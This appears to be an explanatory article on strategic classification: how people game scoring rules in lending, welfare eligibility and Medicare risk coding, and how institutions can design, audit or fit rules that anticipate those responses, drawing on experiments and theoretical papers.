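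In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and said how they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale of how analytical their approach would be, those who expected an AI to judge them averaged 6.00 and those who expected a human averaged 5.59, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 1,166 people matched to the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, found a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The effect was stronger among younger people and did not detectably vary with how much people knew about AI.

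Another experiment, with 1,138 participants, included a group who described themselves with no assessor. They averaged a score of 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. People seem to adjust their answers for any assessor, but more than twice as much for an AI. Participants answered again at least four days later, many with a different assessor in mind. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% would have got the job only under AI assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people near the cutoff would have crossed it just by answering the same questions twice.

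Goergen and colleagues also ran experiments with something at stake. In one, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to between 10, if they all came first, and 26, if they all came last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, so the first group ranked analytical attributes higher. In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants for a real job showed a similar shift, although the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

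The shift seems to come from what people believe AI values. When participants first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the shift disappeared. When they wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people assessed by a human. Telling participants that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but did not remove it.

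When an institution announces that an AI will assess people, its data may change before anyone has learned the rule, and in a direction the rule doesn't reward. The size of the shift is harder to generalize to other settings, because people can call themselves analytical for free, whereas raising a credit score takes money or time.

### Bunching in Colombia's poverty scores

If people hit a cutoff precisely, a lender can work out their reach from its records. Before the lender in the loan example announced its cutoff, each point on the scale held about 1% of applicants. Afterwards, an extra 20% of applicants appear at 60. At 1% per point, they must have come from 20 points of the scale, so the reach is 20. This gives the lender only the ratio of the value of approval to the cost of a point. To work out that a point costs 0.1, the lender also needs to know that approval is worth 2.

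Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a heap of this kind in Colombia's first Census of the Poor, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a formula turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The national government designed the questionnaire and the formula, but municipalities organised the interviews and processed the answers.

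Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, scores had shown no clear break at 47. From 1998, the number of families at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover had records of about 18 million people, so chance can't explain the drop.

Comparing the years before and after a rule becomes known will mislead if something else changes at the same time. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, so more families may really have become poor. Municipalities may also have got better at finding poor neighbourhoods. To test the first possibility, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to give false answers. None of the surveys showed a break at 47. To test the second, they checked where the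 interviews took place and found no shift towards poorer areas that could explain the pattern. They also worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers to make sure the formula itself didn't favour scores just under 47.

The records also contained more direct evidence. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews on a single day, with people from different neighbourhoods who all scored 31.

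Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people in a country of 40 million had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### What else can cause a heap

Bunching shows that somebody responded to a cutoff, but not who. In Colombia, families were rumored to hide their possessions or borrow other people's children for the interview. Camacho and Conover think local politicians were responsible for much of the manipulation. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at the cutoff of 47 was larger in places where the previous race had been close. They found no such link at other times.

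Households in Georgia seem to have manipulated their poverty scores themselves. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a cash benefit that falls sharply for families with a score above 65,000. The distribution of scores from families' first assessments is smooth around this threshold, but final scores bunch just below it. Families can ask for a new assessment after a year, and the share who did so jumps from about 10% just below 65,000 to 30% just above it. Reassessments started by the welfare agency show no such jump.

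Families who asked again often reported less livestock than before, while their land and buildings, which are harder to hide, barely changed. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost at 25% of what the government had originally spent on the families near the line. As a check, they estimated how common manipulation was from the size of the heap alone and got almost the same answer. Some of these requests were probably honest, though, since a family just above the line has the most to gain from correcting a mistake. A family could also sell a cow before the visit and truthfully report owning fewer.

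The main reason not to treat every heap as gaming is that applicants who really improve produce the same heap as those who game the rule. The lender can tell the difference only by waiting to see who repays. In the original example, about 20 of every 21 borrowers with a score of exactly 60 default, whereas people who had improved would repay. A benefits office can't make this check because it has no repayments to observe.

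A real change can also be harmful. Camacho, Conover and Hoyos found that the subsidised insurance in Colombia raised informal employment by about four percentage points. In another survey, almost half of the recipients said they wouldn't take a formal job because they would lose the benefit. The programme was changing how these people earned a living, even though they hadn't lied.

Manipulation can also occur without producing a heap. Noisy responders spread over a range of scores, and under a secret or gradual rule people have no single score at which to stop. A before-and-after comparison can detect some of this manipulation, provided the same kinds of people keep applying. If a lender announces a cutoff of 60 and people at 20 stop applying, the average score will rise even though nobody has raised their score. If some applicants already knew the rule, the "before" period will include their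 manipulation, and the comparison will understate the effect.

### Checking a sample and randomising incentives

An institution can also draw a random sample of records and check them against documents or a home visit, as auditors in the United States check the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers report. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious cases reveals little about everyone else. This method can catch false statements even when they leave no heap in the data. It can't catch an applicant who paid off a credit card for a week or sold a cow to a neighbour, because the record was true on the day.

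Audits also turn up errors that have nothing to do with gaming. In a later audit of Colombia's register, about 56% of the irregular entries belonged to people who had died but were still listed, according to the news site Colombia Reports. An institution that counted every mismatch as manipulation would have more than doubled its estimate of gaming.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning who has a reason to respond. In *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues describe a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, where the government used a census of 25 million households to decide who should get help. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. This gave households there a new reason to think that owning these things could count against them.

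Six months later, in a separate survey, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere. Television sales had not changed, so people were apparently hiding televisions rather than giving them up. The difference later faded, and SIM cards showed no effect. This was good news for a government worried that its questions would stop poor families from buying useful things, but less so for one that relied on the answers.

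Experiments of this kind also have weaknesses. *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset*, a summary from the poverty research network J-PAL, reports a sample of 297,276 households. But the government randomised by province, and there were only 34 provinces, so the experiment could have missed small effects. The households also had to guess what the questions were for. They might have responded much more if someone had told them exactly how much a television would affect their score. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues came closer to this by randomly assigning people payments for changing particular behaviours, which let them estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

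## Choosing features and verifying them

A lender that knows how easily applicants can change each feature still has to decide which features to use. For each one, it should ask how well the feature predicts repayment, how cheaply an applicant can fake it, and whether changing it also changes repayment. A causal feature is one that helps to bring about the outcome and does not merely go along with it. A lender's answers might look like this:

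| Feature | How well it predicts repayment | What faking it takes | Whether changing it helps repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income typed into a form | Well, while people are honest | A keystroke | Earning more does, typing more doesn't |
| Income reported by the employer | Well | A forged document or a helpful employer | Yes |
| Card balance on the day of application | Fairly well | A week's loan from a friend | Only if the debt stays paid |
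| Level of education | Somewhat | A false certificate | Perhaps not, if it mostly reflects family background |

### A score that helps people repay

If the score in the loan example is causal, an applicant who raises it to 60 becomes as reliable as one who started there. A cutoff of 60 then approves everyone who started at 40 or above, and all of them repay. The cutoff of 80, which was the right response to gaming, also makes no errors. But applicants who started between 40 and 60 cannot reach 80, so they don't try to improve, and the lender loses a third of the good loans it could have made.

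With a causal score, the lender also has less need to know how much applicants will raise their scores. If the most they can add doubles to 40 points, a cutoff of 60 approves everyone who started at 20 or above, and they all still repay. When the extra points were pure gaming, the same change meant wrongly approving 40% of applicants.

Most real scores probably lie in between. Suppose each point applicants add to their score improves their ability to repay by only half a point. With a cutoff of 60, an applicant who started at 50 scores 60 but is only as reliable as a 55, and defaults, as does everyone else who raised their score to reach the cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, applicants who started at 50 or above can get approved. The one who started at 50 is now as reliable as a 60, and every approved applicant repays.

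*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a single score when the chance of a good outcome rises steadily with it. The best cutoff is at least as high as it would be if nobody responded, and no higher than it would be if every response were gaming. Raising the cutoff can be worthwhile even when all the improvement is real. In lending, for example, the best cutoff when nobody responds is the score at which a borrower has an even chance of repaying. If the lender keeps that cutoff when people do respond, everyone who raises their score to qualify stops at exactly that score, and half of them default.

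This result assumes that people who move to a new score become as likely to repay as those who already had it. The same reasoning would imply that buying books for a child helps as much as raising the child in a house full of them. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that institutions often lack the knowledge to separate causal features from the rest. Their method avoids that step, but only by assuming that the relationship between scores and repayment stays the same when people's scores change.

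### Which efforts a rule can reward

An institution usually sees people's results but not the effort behind them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when it can still encourage the kind of effort it wants. In their main example, a student divides a fixed budget of effort among studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks and decides how much each counts.

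The mark on piece of work i is F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j), where x_j is the effort spent on activity j, α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the mark, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. Suppose a unit of studying contributes 2 to both the test and homework marks, a unit of cheating contributes 3 to the test alone, and a unit of copying contributes 3 to the homework alone. Raising only one mark then takes less effort by cheating or copying than by studying. But raising both marks as much as one unit of studying does would take 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, a total of 4/3 units of effort.

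The teacher can use this by balancing the weights. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the test counts for a share w of the grade, a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade, a unit of cheating adds 3w and a unit of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying is the best choice if the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, a unit of cheating adds 2.4, so students will cheat on it.

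Now suppose that cheating and copying each contribute 5. Matching a unit of studying takes only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit of dishonest effort, so no choice of weights will make students study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher features can produce the desired effort if people can match it on every feature with less effort of other kinds. They also prove that otherwise some weighted sum of the features will produce it, so the institution gains nothing from a more complicated formula. A computer can find suitable weights efficiently.

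When the check fails, the institution has to make dishonest effort less effective. Suppose the teacher supervises the test closely enough to cut the contribution of cheating from 5 to 3. Matching one unit of studying now takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating plus 2/5 of a unit of copying, slightly more than one unit in total. Studying is then the best use of effort if the test counts for between 60% and about 67% of the grade, even though copying homework is as easy as before.

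The teacher in this model knows how much each activity contributes to each mark, and the students know the grading scheme. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and to people who are unsure about the rule or about how one feature affects another.

The effort a rule encourages can also be harmful. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a tool that assesses risk in the child welfare system. If the tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing as a sign of risk, families may avoid help they need.

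### Why old records don't reveal causes

Suppose a software company notices that good engineers tend to contribute to open-source projects, and starts to favour applicants who do. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may enjoy contributing. Both explanations fit the company's records, but applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will become more skilled only if the first is true.

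*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people have responded to it, minus the average outcome if they had changed nothing. The paper proves that anyone who can reliably design rules with positive improvement can also work out the direction of causation.

The proof uses a hypothetical designer who, given any set of records and any manipulation costs, either returns a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. To test whether contributions cause skill, a researcher names skill as the outcome and sets the costs so that people can change only their contributions. If the designer returns a rule, contributions must affect skill; if not, skill affects contributions. Repeating this test for each pair of directly linked variables gives the direction of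 every link in the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The proof assumes that wherever a causal link exists, some change to the cause would improve the effect.

Records of what people did are generally not enough to draw those causal arrows, so they are generally not enough to design good incentives either. An institution also needs something like an experiment or outside knowledge of how the features work. Incentive design is as hard as causal inference, which people sometimes do successfully, and Miller and colleagues do not treat this difficulty as a computational barrier.

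A rule can lead people to improve even if it uses features that do not cause the outcome. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, yet exams get people to study. Miller and colleagues model this mathematically with a causal feature X that affects the outcome Y, which in turn affects another feature Z. A rule based on Z alone still produces improvement if people find it easier to raise X and Z together than to raise Z by itself. An exam stops encouraging study if a leaked answer sheet makes it easier to raise the mark alone.

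### Learning causes from people's responses

A lender can get the missing information by experimenting, because each rule it announces gives people a reason to change something. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, turn this into a procedure for scores that are weighted sums of features:

1. Announce a rule that ignores every feature, and record the average outcome.
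2. Announce a rule that rewards only one feature, let people respond, and record the average outcome again. The difference shows how much good or harm it does to reward that feature.
3. Repeat this for each of the other features.
4. Give each feature a weight in proportion to the difference it made.

With d features, this takes d + 1 rules, which the institution can try at the same time on separate groups of people. It works because quadratic costs make people's effort proportional to the reward and the outcome is linear in the features, so the effects of rewarding each feature add up. The institution doesn't need to know what actions people can take or which hidden features those actions affect.

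The procedure measures the effect of everything people do in response to a reward, which can differ from the effect of the feature itself. In an invented example by Shavit and colleagues, a car insurer considers rewarding customers who have a motorcycle licence. Knowing how to ride makes drivers safer by one unit, because it teaches them what motorcyclists are likely to do. But learning to ride also gives them a taste for thrills, which makes them less safe by two units. Rewarding the licence therefore causes more accidents, even though the licence is a causal feature with a good effect.

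Car ownership works the other way round. Owning a car does not reduce accidents, but customers who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it, which adds two units of safety. Rewarding ownership would therefore make roads safer but underprice customers who already owned a car and drive no better than before. An insurer that wants accurate prices would choose a different rule from one that wants fewer accidents.

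Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that decisions become much less accurate while the experiment runs. The method also needs new people in each round and outcomes that arrive quickly. A lender of one-month loans could use it more easily than a mortgage bank, which might wait years to learn that it had rewarded the wrong thing. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* develops a related way to recover causal relationships from the changes people make in response to a rule.

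### When causal features remove every error

An institution that has found causal features must still decide whether to use the others too. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice using a causal graph with four variables. The causal features X_c affect the outcome Y. A hidden factor U affects both Y and the spurious features X_s, which predict Y without influencing it. In the paper's lending example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because social background affects both.

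Suppose some loan applicants have savings that the lender can't see. Applicants with savings repay if their score is at least 50, while those without savings repay only if it is at least 60. For scores between 50 and 60, the lender can't tell from the score alone who will repay. Considering education might help the lender guess who has savings, but applicants could then invest in certificates instead of in their ability to repay.

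If the score is causal and applicants can raise it by at least ten points, the lender can ignore education and set the cutoff at 60. Everyone in the ambiguous zone moves up to 60, where they will repay with or without savings. Anyone who can't reach 60 started below 50 and would have defaulted either way. The lender makes no errors, although it never learns who has savings.

Góis and colleagues prove this in a general form. Let s(x_c, u) be a number that is at least zero when the outcome is good, where x_c is the vector of causal features. Let the budget δ be the highest cost people will accept to get a yes. A point x_c is ambiguous if the sign of s depends on u. The bounded-ambiguity condition requires that, from every ambiguous point, some change v of limited size makes s(x_c + v, u) ≥ 0 for every possible u. The theorem also assumes that s is continuous, that s never falls as the causal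 features move in a fixed favourable direction, and that the cost of a change is a standard measure of distance. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold e and a rule using only causal features that makes no errors for any budget δ ≥ e.

The guarantee still holds if people become more determined after the rule takes effect, so underestimating their budget does no harm. Overestimating it can exclude people who would have repaid. For example, if applicants can add only five points, those with savings who started between 50 and 55 would have repaid but will miss the cutoff. If half of all applicants have savings, this group is 2.5% of applicants.

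With a smaller budget, spurious features may be worth using. Góis and colleagues work out a simple case in which the ambiguous zone is 0.5 wide. The best linear rule puts some weight on the spurious feature for budgets just below 1/3, but that weight drops abruptly to zero at 1/3, even though the theorem guarantees perfect decisions only for budgets of 0.5 or more.

In the same case, the people being judged can also gain from the causal rule. With a budget of 0.5, the best linear rule for unmanipulated records approves about 87% of people once they have responded, but 16% of all people receive approvals that turn out badly. The causal rule approves 75%, and all of those approvals turn out well. People do better on average under the causal rule if a wrong approval, such as a mortgage that ends in repossession, harms them by at least 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 that an approval is worth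 to them.

#### When ambiguity has no limit

The condition fails if the hidden factor matters at every income, because then no amount of improvement makes repayment certain. Góis and colleagues analyse this case with cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A default by a borrower rated 99.9% safe counts about ten times as much as one by a borrower rated 50% safe.

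The error comes from missing information, the change in people's behaviour, and the randomness that would remain even with full information. If a rule uses only causal features, the change in behaviour adds no error, because a causal feature such as income affects repayment in the same way after people respond. The missing information adds at most H(U), the entropy of the hidden factor, which is no more than one bit if the factor has two possible values. A rule that uses every feature has less error from missing information, but if a lender fitted it to old records, the error from changed behaviour has no upper limit.

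That last result is less alarming for a lender that only approves or rejects loans, since its error rate can't exceed 100%. It matters more to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

Góis and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data. As the simulated people's budgets for changing their features grew, the best rule put less weight on the spurious feature and eventually ignored it. After people responded, the rule that used both features did far worse than the rule that used only the causal one when the spurious feature was much easier to change, and slightly better when it was much harder to change. A further test took applicants' incomes and ages from a real credit dataset but simulated the hidden factor and the outcomes, with income set as the cause. Age, which real applicants can misreport but not change, was the spurious feature. These tests show that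 the mathematics works as intended, but a lender cannot use them to learn whether income is a cause of repayment among its own customers.

### Making lies more expensive than improvement

A feature can be causal and still be trivially easy to fake, because the lender sees only a record of it. Earning more money helps people repay a loan, for example, but an applicant can write a larger number on the form without earning more.

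Suppose the score in the loan example is causal and a real point costs 0.1, but applicants can also add a false point for 0.05. They will then lie rather than improve, adding up to 40 false points to get approved. With a cutoff of 60, the lender approves everyone who starts at 20 or above, and half of its loans go bad. The lender can prevent this by making a false point cost slightly more than a real one. If checking documents raises the cost of a false point to 0.11, applicants who start between 40 and 60 improve to 60 and repay.

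Institutions can often make a feature harder to fake by changing its source or how it is measured. An employer or tax office has less reason than the applicant to overstate the applicant's income. A card balance averaged over a year is much harder to fake than the balance on one day. Features that an inspector can see, like the land and buildings in Georgia's poverty assessments, are also harder to fake. If a lender can verify education but not income, education may be the better feature to use, even though it does not cause repayment.

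Checking everyone is expensive, so many institutions audit a sample and punish the people they catch. Let v be the value of approval to the applicant, p the chance of an audit, and L the penalty on top of losing the loan. If lying has no other downside and audits always detect it, a liar expects to gain (1 − p)v − pL. To make this zero or less, the penalty must be at least v(1 − p)/p. A lender that only refuses the people it catches therefore has to audit everyone. If approval is worth 2 and the lender audits one application in ten, the penalty must be at least 18, or nine times the value of approval. If it audits half of all applications, a penalty of 2 is enough.

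A fixed penalty also changes who is tempted to lie. An applicant at 5 has as much to gain as one at 55, whereas only people near the cutoff cheat when each false point has a cost. If the fixed penalty is too small, the lender can expect false applications from the whole range of scores, including the people least likely to repay. A very large penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because some people can't pay it, people using stolen names won't be there to pay it, and it falls just as heavily on an honest applicant whose employer made a mistake.

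### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Most of its members now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. The payment for each member depends on a risk score, which rises with the diagnoses on the member's record. If a new diagnosis code raises a member's score from 1.0 to 1.1, the insurer is paid roughly 10% more for that member. The insurers are therefore the decision subjects, although the records describe patients.

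Disease is a causal feature because it makes people need more care. A diagnosis code only records disease, and adding one doesn't make a patient sicker. Insurers can add codes by inventing illnesses or by looking harder for real ones. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors for the services they provide, so they have less reason to record every condition. The same patient can therefore have a higher risk score with a private insurer even if every recorded diagnosis is real.

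Different kinds of people choose each system, so comparing the systems' average scores would not show how much of the difference comes from coding. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) instead tracked the average score of all older people in a market as private plans grew. If both systems code the same way, people moving between them does not change this average. If private plans record scores 10% higher for the same people, and their market share rises from 20% to 40%, the average rises by about 2%. Scores did rise as private plans gained members, and worsening health did not explain the increase.

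UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually* reports that researchers put the inflation at 6% to 16%, depending on the plan. It was highest where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation. An insurer has to get codes from doctors, and getting more of them is presumably easier when it owns the practice.

The latest official estimates come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC projects that coding differences will make Medicare Advantage risk scores about 10% higher in 2026 than they would be for the same people in traditional Medicare. The government must by law cut the scores by at least 5.9% and has never cut them by more. That leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. MedPAC attributes another $57 billion of extra spending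 to private plans attracting people who need less care than their scores predict.

Insurers dispute these figures. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, put the coding difference at only 1.5–2%. If that is what remains after the 5.9% cut, the overpayment would be about half MedPAC's estimate. Both sides have to estimate the scores the same people would have had in the other system, because nobody can observe them.

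The 5.9% cut is a crude remedy because it treats every insurer alike. In 2024, eight organisations had scores averaging more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare, so their scores were still at least 13% too high after the cut. Meanwhile, 16% of members were in plans whose excess coding was smaller than the cut, and these plans lost money for inflation they had not caused. A flat cut also does little to discourage insurers from adding codes, since they still get about 94% of the extra payment for each one.

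Audits target false codes more directly, but they can't remove the whole excess. An auditor who finds a genuine illness in the patient's notes will confirm the code, even if a doctor in traditional Medicare would never have recorded it. The formula still overpays, because its weights come from traditional Medicare, where people with the same illnesses have fewer codes.

CMS has therefore also changed the features, phasing in a revised formula, V28, from 2024 to 2026. Under V28, CMS no longer pays extra for protein-calorie malnutrition, angina, or leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. Doctors have considerable discretion over when to record these conditions. CMS also now pays the same for diabetes with or without complications, which reduces the reward for upgrading a diagnosis. MedPAC estimates that the new formula reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three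 years.

Dropping the malnutrition code also removes the extra payment for patients who really are malnourished and cost more to treat. Medicare introduced risk scores to stop insurers from designing plans that appeal only to healthy people. When CMS removes a condition from the formula, insurers have one less reason to exaggerate, but this can also give them a reason to avoid patients who have the condition. In UT News, Geruso argues for giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, which would keep some of the payment for patients who really have them.

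## Fitting a rule that anticipates the response

In the loan example, a cutoff of 80 keeps out every unqualified applicant, but qualified applicants who started below 80 have to pay for points. The lender can find this cutoff from its old records. In those records, a cutoff of 60 best separates good borrowers from bad ones on the scores they had before anyone responded, and the lender adds 20 points to it. The resulting rule is strategy-robust, meaning that the lender has fitted it to the features people will show once it is in force.

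The lender only has to decide how far to raise the cutoff when it uses one score, but when it uses several features it also has to decide how much weight to give each one, which depends on how much money or effort people need to change it.

### Putting a price on each set of features

Hardt and colleagues solve this problem for costs they call separable. In the simplest case, every set of features x has a cost g(x), and moving from x to x′ costs max{0, g(x′) − g(x)}. A family that has 50 books and wants to show 100 pays for 50 more.

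As before, people choose the cheapest accepted set of features, provided that moving to it costs them less than 2. Two rules whose cheapest accepted sets have the same price therefore approve exactly the same people, however different the rules look. The institution loses nothing by considering only rules that accept everyone whose features have a price of at least s, which leaves it one number to choose. The algorithm works like this:

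1. Calculate the price of the features in each training record.
2. Add 2 to each price. Each total is a candidate for the cutoff s.
3. For each candidate, count the records that a cutoff of s − 2 would get wrong. This estimates the errors that a cutoff of s will cause after people respond.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

In the loan example, each point costs 0.1, so a score of 60 has a price of 6. The best candidate is a price of 8, which corresponds to a score of 80.

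Given enough random records of people who have not yet responded, the algorithm is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to come within ε of the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people's best responses. This holds no matter how complicated the true boundary between qualified and unqualified people is, because their responses blur its details. The proof's formula for how many records are enough is very conservative. It gives about 1.75 million for coming within five percentage points with 95% confidence, though a lender choosing a single cutoff should need far fewer.

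The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. The rule weights features by how hard they are to change, so it will do badly if the features that are hardest to change have little to do with repayment. The cost formula also assumes that people can trade one feature for another at no loss, but few loan applicants could exchange years of employment for a lower card balance.

Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to people who can choose among several methods of changing their features, each requiring different amounts of money or effort for a given change. The institution sets a cutoff for each method and accepts only people who clear them all. The number of cutoff combinations to check grows quickly, reaching about a billion with 1,000 records and three methods.

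For costs in general, they prove that no efficient algorithm can get very close to the best rule unless P = NP, even if the institution knows everyone's true label. The proof uses two costs: 1.5, which people will bear to get a yes, and 2.5, which they won't. The costs therefore determine who can reach which features. The institution can let qualified people in only by accepting features that some unqualified people can also reach. It must choose features that the same unqualified people can reach, so that it lets in as few of them as possible. This is as hard as deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. "Very close" means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, one percentage point.

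Hardt and colleagues also tested the algorithm for separable costs on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. The researchers chose 15 features and guessed how much business a spammer would lose by changing each one. For example, they assumed that removing a link would lose a spammer much more business than adding words.

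They then made the guesses wrong on purpose by having the simulated spammers respond to costs with different weights and an extra term that the algorithm's formula could not represent. The algorithm still beat a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, even when there was only a little gaming. A hybrid that mixed the two sets of weights was often a better compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming. The costs were rough guesses and no real spammer responded, so the test shows only that the method can tolerate some error in its assumptions.

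### Training through the response

Many modern systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) builds people's responses into this procedure. Ordinary training minimises the total error on the recorded features. This version minimises Σᵢ L(Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ, f), where Δ_f(xᵢ) is what person i will show in response to rule f, yᵢ is the true label and L measures the error. The rule f appears twice because it affects both what people show and how the institution judges it.

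The difficulty is that best responses jump. An applicant who started at 60 adds 20 points if the cutoff is 80 and none if it is 80.1. Gradient descent needs to know how a response changes when the rule changes slightly, and for most applicants near that limit the answer is either "hardly at all" or "completely". Levanon and Rosenfeld get round this in four steps:

1. Replace the jump from no to yes with the smooth curve σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1), where z is the distance from the cutoff. A smaller τ makes the curve steeper and closer to a real cutoff.
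2. Find each person's response to the smooth rule. The first half of the formula makes this hard, so replace it with a straight line that touches it at the person's current position. Solve the easier problem, move the person to the solution and repeat until they stop moving.
3. Use a solver that also calculates how the final response would shift if the weights changed.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the features people would now show.

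The institution can change one part of this method without redesigning the rest. If it doesn't know how hard it is for people to change their features, it can train against the worst case in a plausible range. It can also restrict simulated applicants to realistic combinations of features, ruling out, for example, a high income with no tax. Sometimes it can control how hard a feature is to change. For example, a bank that counts an applicant's credit cards may issue cards itself, and can decide how easy they are to get while fitting the rule.

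The method has no guarantee like the one for separable costs. It may settle on a rule that is better than similar rules but far from the best, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding even a locally best rule like this can be intractable. The rule must also be a weighted sum of the features people can change, although it can use the other features in any way. A neural network can first convert all the features into an internal representation, but then the institution has to specify what it costs people to move within that representation. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) computes responses to curved boundaries by a different method, which reproduced the exact best response on a linear rule, where that response is known.

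### Unequal ability to manipulate

A simpler model shows why an institution should give some features less weight. Suppose the institution predicts a number y, such as how much a person can repay, with the formula a + bx. If raising x by d costs people cd²/2, they raise it by b/c, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example. The institution then predicts a + bx + b²/c, where x is the original value.

If c is the same for everyone, so is the last term. The institution can then lower the intercept a by b²/c, and its predictions will be exactly as accurate as they were before anyone responded. Each person still spends b²/2c on manipulation that gains them nothing.

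If c varies, no intercept is right for everyone. Two people with the same true x will show different values, and the institution can't tell which of them is better at manipulation. Suppose that 1/c is independent of x and y. With the best intercept, the mean squared error is

Var(y) − 2b·Cov(x,y) + b²·Var(x) + b⁴·Var(1/c).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best slope:

b·Var(x) + 2b³·Var(1/c) = Cov(x,y).

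When everyone has the same ability, Var(1/c) is zero and this is the slope of an ordinary regression. Suppose instead that Var(x), Var(1/c) and Cov(x,y) all equal 1. The ordinary slope is then 1, and it would remove 1 from the variance of y if people didn't respond. When they do respond, it removes nothing, so the institution does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best slope is 0.59, which removes 0.71.

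Frankel and Kartik would have an institution commit to a rule that puts less weight on manipulable data than the data will later seem to justify. In this example, if the institution announces a slope of 0.59 and then runs a regression on the records people produce in response, the regression will give a slope of 0.74. People would manipulate more if the institution then switched to 0.74, even though that slope fits the existing records better. The only slope that a regression on the resulting records would reproduce is 0.68, which removes 0.68 of the variance, slightly less than the institution removes by staying at 0.59.

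Manipulation can also make predictions better. A company that tests programmers might find that those who are good at gaming the test are also better at the job. If the covariance between 1/c and y is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the best slope rises to 0.79 and reduces the mean squared error by 1.19, more than the institution could have reduced it if nobody had responded.

When a rule uses several features, the institution can also shift weight to those that are harder to change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates an outcome that depends almost entirely on the first of three features, which is also the easiest to change. Half of the people can change features ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression gives the first feature a weight of 3.01 and has a mean squared error of 0.25 on the old records. When people respond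 to the rule, the error rises to 4,198. Correcting the intercept would reduce it to about 1,700.

The robust rule gives the first feature a weight of only 0.29. It gives 0.50 to the second, which correlates with the first and is twice as hard to change. After people respond, its error is 6.86, compared with about 10 for a rule that ignores every feature. It therefore avoids a very large error but explains less than a third of the variation in the outcome.

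### The phone-app experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues then tried the approach on real people. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the centre. Recruiters approached people in public places and phoned others from lists that included participants in earlier studies. The participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones.

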